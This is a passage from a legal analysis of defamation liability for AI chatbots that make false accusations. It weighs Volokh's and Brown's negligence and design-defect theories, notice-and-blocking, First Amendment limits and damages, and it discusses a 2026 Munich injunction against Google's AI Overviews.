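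Treating defamatory output as a product defect would still raise a policy question that Volokh discusses in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He considers whether courts should limit liability for negligent design to harm to people and property, excluding harm to reputation even in libel suits. The argument for this limit is that a car crash injures society more seriously than a false statement does. Volokh finds the question hard and does not adopt the limit.

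### Defects and reasonable alternative designs

Brown argues that a model could have a design defect if its design made defamatory statements likely. Kaminski cites four examples from Brown's article: the company might train the model on datasets full of falsehoods, favour sensational content over accuracy, take no steps to reduce hallucinations, or fail to test the system.

A plaintiff would have to connect any of these to their injury. Flawed training data probably does not explain R.R.'s, because ChatGPT might have put the guilty plea together from accurate data. A preference for sensational content would be difficult to prove without the company's internal records. The lack of steps to prevent hallucination fits his case best.

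Volokh offers some evidence about testing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. He observes that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discusses hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and help with finding illegal content, but never mentions libel, defamation or reputation. He also cites a 2007 California decision that let a jury consider a manufacturer's failure to think about a particular kind of injury when deciding whether its design was defective. But testing only reveals a problem, so R.R. would also have to show that OpenAI could have done something about it.

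In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) explain what such proof might look like. They wrote the brief for a New York University law school clinic, which submitted it in *Walters* as an outside adviser supporting neither side. Citing Brown, they recommend using the design-defect rules to assess negligence within a defamation claim.

Musser and colleagues point out that many computer scientists regard hallucination as inherent in language models, so developers can reduce it but not eliminate it. If knowing of this general risk were enough to make a company negligent, releasing any language model would be negligent. They therefore urged the court to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the output about him. Under Georgia law, an alternative design must have been a "marketable reality and technologically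 feasible" when the company designed the product. Walters later lost on negligence partly because he lacked evidence of such a design.

Competitors' practices can help prove that an alternative design was feasible. Musser and colleagues cite as examples Anthropic's use, from 2022, of human-annotated examples to train its model to give more helpful answers, and the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. They compare a company that ignores such an industry norm to a publisher that ignores the profession's usual standards for investigating a story.

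Under the timing requirement, R.R. could not use o1 to show that ChatGPT was defective in March 2023, because OpenAI had not yet released it. GPT-4 is a more promising comparison, since it was available that month and did not repeat the claim that he had pleaded guilty. But Volokh also found that GPT-4 produced false accusations against law professors, so R.R. would need evidence that it produced fewer false accusations overall and that OpenAI could reasonably have offered it to the same users.

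Benchmarks could supply some of that evidence. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested 21 models with more than 60,000 terms and entities that do not exist. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases, and even frontier models failed to abstain, especially when the question assumed that the term or entity was real. Somebody who asks what crime R.R. committed similarly assumes that there was a crime. The test does not measure accusations against real people, so its rates are weak evidence of how often libel occurs. A similar test that did measure them could help a plaintiff by identifying a safer model, or help the defendant if all its competitors did equally badly.

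Musser and colleagues separately consider a company's conduct after release. They compare the company to an employer who fails to supervise an employee, and suggest that failing to filter output or monitor misuse could also be negligent. A private plaintiff could then rely on the lack of a filter without proving that anyone at the company knew of the falsehood.

Failure to warn is a much less promising theory for libel victims. Conway allowed such a claim in *Garcia*, where the user was also the person harmed. A warning in ChatGPT's window is shown to the person asking about R.R., and R.R. may never see it. He would have to argue that a better warning would have stopped the reader from believing the accusation. OpenAI already displays general warnings, which helped it win *Walters*. To give a more specific warning, it would have to know which answers were false. Sneed refused to impose a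 duty to warn on the mushroom book's publisher for much the same reason. If OpenAI knew an answer was false, it should block the answer instead of labelling it.

### Volokh's precautions

Volokh uses the design-defect test too. He thinks that when the law allows a libel plaintiff to win by proving negligence, courts should ask whether the company omitted a reasonable precaution. He first suggests having the program check whether any quotation it gives exists in its training data. If that isn't feasible, the company could stop the program from using quotation marks except when a user has asked for fiction. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are real, and in many of Volokh's tests most of the quotations were wrong, so users would not lose much.

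Neither precaution would have stopped ChatGPT's first answer about R.R., which gave the guilty plea without quoting anyone. Volokh also suggests that, before the user sees an answer, a program could automatically recheck it if it appears to accuse someone of misconduct. That might have stopped the answer about R.R. Volokh had asked GPT-4 for law professors with criminal convictions, and one of its answers described plagiarism allegations against a real professor. When he asked for more detail, GPT-4 produced an apology and a statement that there had been no such allegations.

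A model may be unreliable at checking its own accusations. When Volokh questioned the guilty plea in the R.R. conversation, ChatGPT added details instead of withdrawing the claim, and it also reaffirmed its accusation against Mark Walters. A plaintiff who proposed automatic rechecking would need to show how often it catches errors, and checking against outside documents might well be more reliable than asking the same model again.

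Brown and Volokh would both examine what the developer could have done before anyone complained, and Volokh's precautions are examples of the steps against hallucination that Brown has in mind. But Kaminski seems wrong to write that Volokh grounds notice-and-blocking in Brown's idea of starting from products liability. As The Volokh Conspiracy sets out the theory, it depends on what a company knows after a complaint, and its authorities are *Harte-Hanks* and the rules for bookstores and property owners, so it would hold even if every court refused to treat a chatbot as a product.

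Kaminski's remark fits Volokh's argument about negligent design better, though the dates leave even that influence uncertain. Volokh posted the design-defect analogy from a draft before the journal had published the symposium, and said in *Zoom Workshopping Large Libel Models* that he hoped to finish the article by mid-May. The Washington Times (2023) had reported in April that scholars were already split between defamation and product liability. Volokh may have seen Brown's work early as the journal's editor, but she was not the only person with the idea.

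### Weighing a precaution against its cost

A court that uses the design-defect test has to compare the harm a precaution would prevent with its cost and any loss of usefulness. In an invented example, a chatbot makes 4,000 false accusations a year, each causing $1,000 of harm. An automatic check that costs $2 million a year would prevent 75% of them, or $3 million of harm. A company that omitted the check would look unreasonable because the harm prevented exceeds the cost.

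Now suppose the check also blocks true answers worth $2 million a year to users. Its full cost rises to $4 million, which is $1 million more than the harm it averts, so omitting it looks reasonable. This result depends on the $2 million figure, which is very hard to estimate because accurate answers about somebody's past have no market price. The value of a reputation is almost as uncertain. If the average harm were $1,400 instead of $1,000, the check would avert $4.2 million in harm and would be worth having.

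Volokh accepts that some proposed designs will fail this test because they are infeasible or make the product much less useful. Designs that pass will not protect everyone. In this example, 1,000 people a year would still be falsely accused even with the check in place. If the company had otherwise taken reasonable care, those people could not recover for negligence. They would have to complain to the company and hope that it blocked the accusation from then on.

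## Remedies and free speech under the two approaches

A hypothetical case shows who could recover under each approach. In March a man looking for a dentist asks a chatbot about Dr. Ellis. The chatbot falsely says she was convicted of insurance fraud, and he goes elsewhere. Ellis hears about the answer in May and sends the company proof that she has no criminal record. In June the chatbot gives the same answer to another prospective patient, who also goes elsewhere.

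If Ellis is a private figure, Volokh's duty to block covers the June answer, because it came after her complaint. To recover for the March answer, she would have to prove negligence by showing that the company omitted a reasonable precaution, such as automatically rechecking accusations of crime. She would have to show the same omission if the court followed Brown's suggestion to use products liability law to assess fault within a defamation suit. In a separate product claim, she would argue that the omission made the chatbot defective.

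Now suppose Ellis presents a popular television show and counts as a public figure. In a defamation suit she must prove actual malice. Nobody at the company knew about the accusation in March, so she would probably recover nothing for the first lost patient, even if the chatbot was carelessly designed. A separate product claim might cover that loss, but only if the First Amendment allows it.

| Ellis's status and the date of the answer | What she must prove for defamation | What she must prove in a separate product claim | What the company should have changed |
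|---|---|---|---|
| Private figure, March | Negligence | Defective design | The design |
| Public figure, March | Actual malice, which she probably cannot show | Defective design, if the First Amendment allows the claim | The design |
| Private figure, June | Negligence; actual malice would bring larger damages | Defective design | The design, or the filter after her complaint |
| Public figure, June | Actual malice, which an ignored complaint may show | Defective design, if the First Amendment allows the claim | The design, or the filter after her complaint |

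The duty to block helps only people who find out about a falsehood and complain. Ellis was lucky that somebody told her, since patients who pick another dentist rarely explain why. If she had never heard, the chatbot could have repeated the accusation for years, and the company would have had no duty to stop it. A duty to design the chatbot carefully would protect her from the first answer, and would protect people who never learn what a chatbot says about them, though she would still have to find out before she could sue.

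### Damages and proof of harm

In most states a libel plaintiff does not have to prove financial loss. But if Ellis proves only negligence, *Gertz* limits her to compensation for injury she can prove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes this injury as damage to reputation and the financial loss or distress that follows. The limit applies only to matters of public concern, but it would probably cover her case because courts generally put accusations of crime in that category. Volokh thinks some courts would make an exception for a low-profile crime.

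If each patient would have brought Ellis $2,000 in profit, the March answer supports a claim for $2,000 plus damages for any distress she can prove. That would not pay for an expert on chatbot design, and Musser and colleagues accept that plaintiffs may need one to identify a reasonable alternative design. The June answer cost her the same amount, but if the company ignored her complaint, she could also seek presumed and punitive damages. So even a private figure who could sue without complaining first may need to have complained for her case to be worth bringing.

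Volokh agrees that a single answer to a single user may not be worth a lawsuit. But other people may have asked the same question, and a plaintiff can subpoena the company's logs to check. If the man in March told his neighbours about the conviction, most states would also let Ellis recover for the resulting harm, because it is foreseeable that people will repeat discreditable stories. Some states appear to reject this rule.

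Goldberg is less optimistic about private plaintiffs. In Jotwell, he agrees that somebody who can prove that an employer rejected them because of a chatbot's false answer has a strong claim. But he says that a person who learns from a friend that a certain question produces a libel, and doesn't know which neighbours or colleagues have seen it, will struggle to prove that it caused any loss. This is particularly true because courts have become more willing to second-guess juries' awards. A prominent disclaimer could also make a judge doubt that anyone acted on the answer, even if it does not defeat the claim outright.

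Presumed damages exist partly to solve this problem, but they may not remain available. Goldberg cites a March 2023 draft of the American Law Institute's new *Restatement* on defamation, which would give only nominal damages to certain plaintiffs who offer no specific evidence of harm to their reputation. Ellis might be able to use company logs to show that 40 people asked about her and read the accusation, but the logs would not show how many of them would otherwise have become patients.

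Businesses can find it easier to prove a loss. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google over false statements in its AI output, can point to terminated contracts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Ellis would have the same difficulty with a separate product claim, because she would still have to prove that the defect injured her. Goldberg concludes that there is more reason to fear too little liability than too much. He also thinks Congress may protect AI companies after a few courts rule against them, as it protected internet companies in 1996.

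### First Amendment protection of AI output

Volokh's argument for liability starts from the position that AI output is protected speech. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) bases this position partly on companies' choices. They select training data, adjust the model in response to human feedback and build in safeguards, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's editorial direction without writing the articles.

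This argument is open to doubt. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), four Supreme Court justices questioned whether an AI's decisions about removing posts deserve the same protection as human ones. The law professor Dan Burk compares AI output to patterns in clouds, in which people may find meaning that nobody put there.

Volokh therefore relies more on the rights of the people who read the output. The First Amendment protects a right to receive information even when the speaker has no rights of their own. Aristotle is dead and has no constitutional rights, but Americans have a right to read him. Similarly, a state law that stopped chatbots from criticizing the government would deprive users of arguments they might find persuasive. Users' own speech is also at stake when they use a chatbot to draft or research something they intend to publish.

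Defamation remains an exception to First Amendment protection because, as the Supreme Court said in *Gertz*, false statements of fact have no constitutional value. The First Amendment still affects libel cases through the rules on fault. Making companies pay for every mistake would have what lawyers call a chilling effect, because the companies would also withhold true statements they could not be sure of, such as an accurate report that some other dentist has a fraud conviction.

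### Public figures and *Counterman v. Colorado*

The main objection to Brown's approach is that it might let public figures avoid the actual malice rule. Kaminski, in Jotwell, calls it "a sort of hack" and notes that Brown does not really ask whether today's Supreme Court would accept it.

Kaminski's doubt comes from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Colorado had convicted a man of sending threatening messages to a musician, under a test based on how a reasonable person would see them. The Supreme Court required proof that he had at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find the messages threatening. It reasoned that an objective test would deter people from lawful speech that comes close to being a threat. A design-defect test is also objective, since a company can fail it even if nobody there suspects that a particular statement is false. Kaminski still thinks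 *Counterman* leaves some room for Brown's approach, and hopes the approach survives.

Older cases may be a bigger obstacle. In *Sullivan*, Alabama argued that the First Amendment did not apply to a lawsuit between private parties. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free-speech group FIRE, recounts that the Supreme Court disagreed because a court that applies tort law to speech is exercising state power, whatever form the case takes. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Court required actual malice when a public figure sued over a parody for emotional distress instead of libel. Plaintiffs therefore probably cannot avoid the rule by calling a false sentence a product defect. The televised Dr. Ellis would most likely lose her separate claim over the March answer.

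Kaminski's objection hardly affects Brown's other proposal, in which a court uses the design-defect test to decide whether a company was negligent. *Gertz* allows private figures to win by proving negligence, and *Counterman* did not overrule it. The court would have to consider only whether the company omitted a reasonable alternative design, because *Gertz* does not allow liability without fault. Tone points out that many of the best-known suits against AI developers include claims for strict products liability, which requires no proof of fault. Those claims would be hard to sustain in a libel case, even for a private figure.

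Public figures could still use evidence about design to prove actual malice, but not as a substitute for it. Musser and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model on posts from 4chan, a website notorious for conspiracy theories about Hillary Clinton and other prominent people. If the developer knows that the posts are full of damaging falsehoods about Clinton, they argue, a court could infer that it recklessly disregarded the risk of libelling her. They also reject OpenAI's position in *Walters* that the plaintiff must name an employee who wrote, reviewed or knew about the output. But their example depends on the developer knowing about falsehoods about particular people, so the argument would rarely help someone like Ellis, whose fraud conviction the chatbot made up.

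### Volokh's worries about negligent design

Volokh thinks private figures should be able to sue over negligent design, but in The Volokh Conspiracy he gives several reasons for hesitation. One is that juries may get the engineering wrong. Ellis's expert would testify that an automatic check was feasible, the company's expert would testify that it would have ruined the chatbot, and jurors with no technical training would have to choose between them. Jurors may also sympathize with an injured dentist against a large corporation, and decide that even the best available design was unreasonable because it let a libel through.

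A company has to pay to defend a lawsuit even if it wins. Volokh noted that OpenAI had more than $10 billion in funding in 2023 and could afford good lawyers, insurance and the occasional award of damages. A new competitor might be unable to get insurance and might decide not to enter the market. Companies that do enter may reduce their risk by limiting what their chatbots reveal about real people, so users would also lose accurate information.

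Volokh's most distinctive worry is that a chatbot probably cannot reliably tell whether the person it is describing is a public or private figure. A reporter knows that a merely careless mistake about a senator will not lead to liability, and can take extra care over a story about a private person. To be safe, a chatbot's maker might soften the chatbot's answers about everyone, including the officials whom *Sullivan* was meant to leave open to criticism. A current model should have little trouble recognizing a senator, so the problem is likely to be worst for people of limited fame. Even judges have to argue over their status, as they did with the radio host Mark Walters and the author James Keene.

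Volokh calls the question hard and does not conclude that these worries justify immunity. People have raised similar objections to design-defect suits in many other industries, and the law has generally allowed the suits anyway. He also quotes Justice White's observation that businesses outside the media must pay for the damage they cause as a cost of doing business.

Tone is more opposed to liability, though he writes mainly about users who are harmed by following a chatbot's advice. He argues that AI developers, unlike newspapers, cannot review every sentence before it is published, so they would respond to liability by stopping their chatbots from discussing whole subjects. He also argues that people can judge ideas for themselves and reject bad ones. This argument is weaker in a libel case, because Ellis loses patients when other people believe the chatbot, however sceptical she is.

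### A privilege for tentative answers

Volokh considers a new immunity based on the idea that a chatbot's answer is only a first attempt at research, which the user should check before acting on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* calls this perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies from libel suits. The immunity would resemble the privilege for reports to the police. If a woman suspects that her neighbour is beating his children, the law encourages her to report it even though she may be wrong, because the police will investigate before they act.

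Volokh rejects the immunity because many users will not investigate. He imagines a doctor whose name brings up a false quotation about malpractice. A prospective patient has plenty of other doctors to choose from and little reason to check, but many such decisions could ruin the doctor's practice. Ellis lost two patients this way. The problem may get worse as chatbots become more accurate, since users will have less reason to doubt them.

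The existing privileges also have safeguards that chatbots lack. The law can punish people who knowingly lie to the authorities, officials in some proceedings can strike improper statements from the record, and the accused may get a hearing. Ellis has no chance to answer the accusation before the patient reads it. Qualified privileges, which protect honest mistakes, usually cover only statements made to a narrow audience for a particular purpose, whereas a chatbot can give the same answer to anyone who asks.

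### Bad complaints and blocked truths

Notice-and-blocking avoids some of Volokh's worries about negligent design. The company needs to act only on the accusations people report, so it has less reason to soften its answers about everyone else. It also matters less whether Ellis is a public figure, because ignoring a well-supported complaint can amount to actual malice. A jury would find it easier to decide whether the company received her proof and did nothing than whether it should have designed the chatbot differently. But if the company installed a filter and the accusation still got through, the jury would again have to choose between experts.

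Volokh acknowledges in The Volokh Conspiracy that reading complaints and making basic checks will take time and money. A new company with few users should receive fewer complaints than OpenAI, but it would still have to build the filter.

The greater danger to free speech comes from dishonest or mistaken complaints. Suppose another dentist does have a fraud conviction but writes to the company to deny it. An employee could spend an hour searching court records or simply block the statement. Blocking is faster and carries almost no legal risk, since a patient who never learns of the conviction is unlikely to have a claim against the company. If the employee leaves the statement up and it turns out to be false, the company could face punitive damages. A federal appeals court described the same incentive in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), when it refused to hold online services liable for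 users' posts they had been notified about.

Because Volokh excludes genuine disputes from the duty, the company would have a good defence if it left up an accurate account of the convicted dentist's case. But relying on that defence would mean checking the facts and, if necessary, going to court over one sentence about a stranger, so many companies would probably block the sentence instead.

### The Munich injunction

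Munich's regional court took a different view of AI output on 28 May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop making certain claims about two local publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews had included claims that the companies lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. These claims were based partly on a law firm's warning about a different business. The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers complained again through its online form. A similar Overview appeared on 10 February.

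The publishers did not have to prove fault, because German law does not require it for an injunction against an unlawful interference. The injunction gave them no damages, but Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. By the time of the judgment the Overviews had changed, and some expressly distinguished the publishers from the dubious business. The court still found a risk of repetition because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty.

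The judges accepted that Google might have to check an Overview only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. For ordinary search results, German law limits the duty to obvious violations. The judges refused to apply that limit to Overviews, because Google could compare its summary with the pages behind it, and because the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages over claims that the pages did not contain.

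Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the court denied AI statements free speech protection, but the judgment is less sweeping. The court accepted that Google can in principle invoke Germany's constitutional right to free expression, but gave that right little weight because an algorithm's opinion is nobody's personal conviction and offering AI search is mainly a business activity. Volokh would object that this reasoning overlooks readers. The court did consider whether users need AI Overviews, but concluded that ordinary links already make the internet usable.

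Google also had to show that the damaging factual claims were probably true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. That rule makes it risky to let a chatbot summarize real complaints about a business, the kind of chilling effect that American fault rules are meant to prevent. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reported on 3 July that Google said it would appeal. There appears to have been no decision on an appeal by late 2026.
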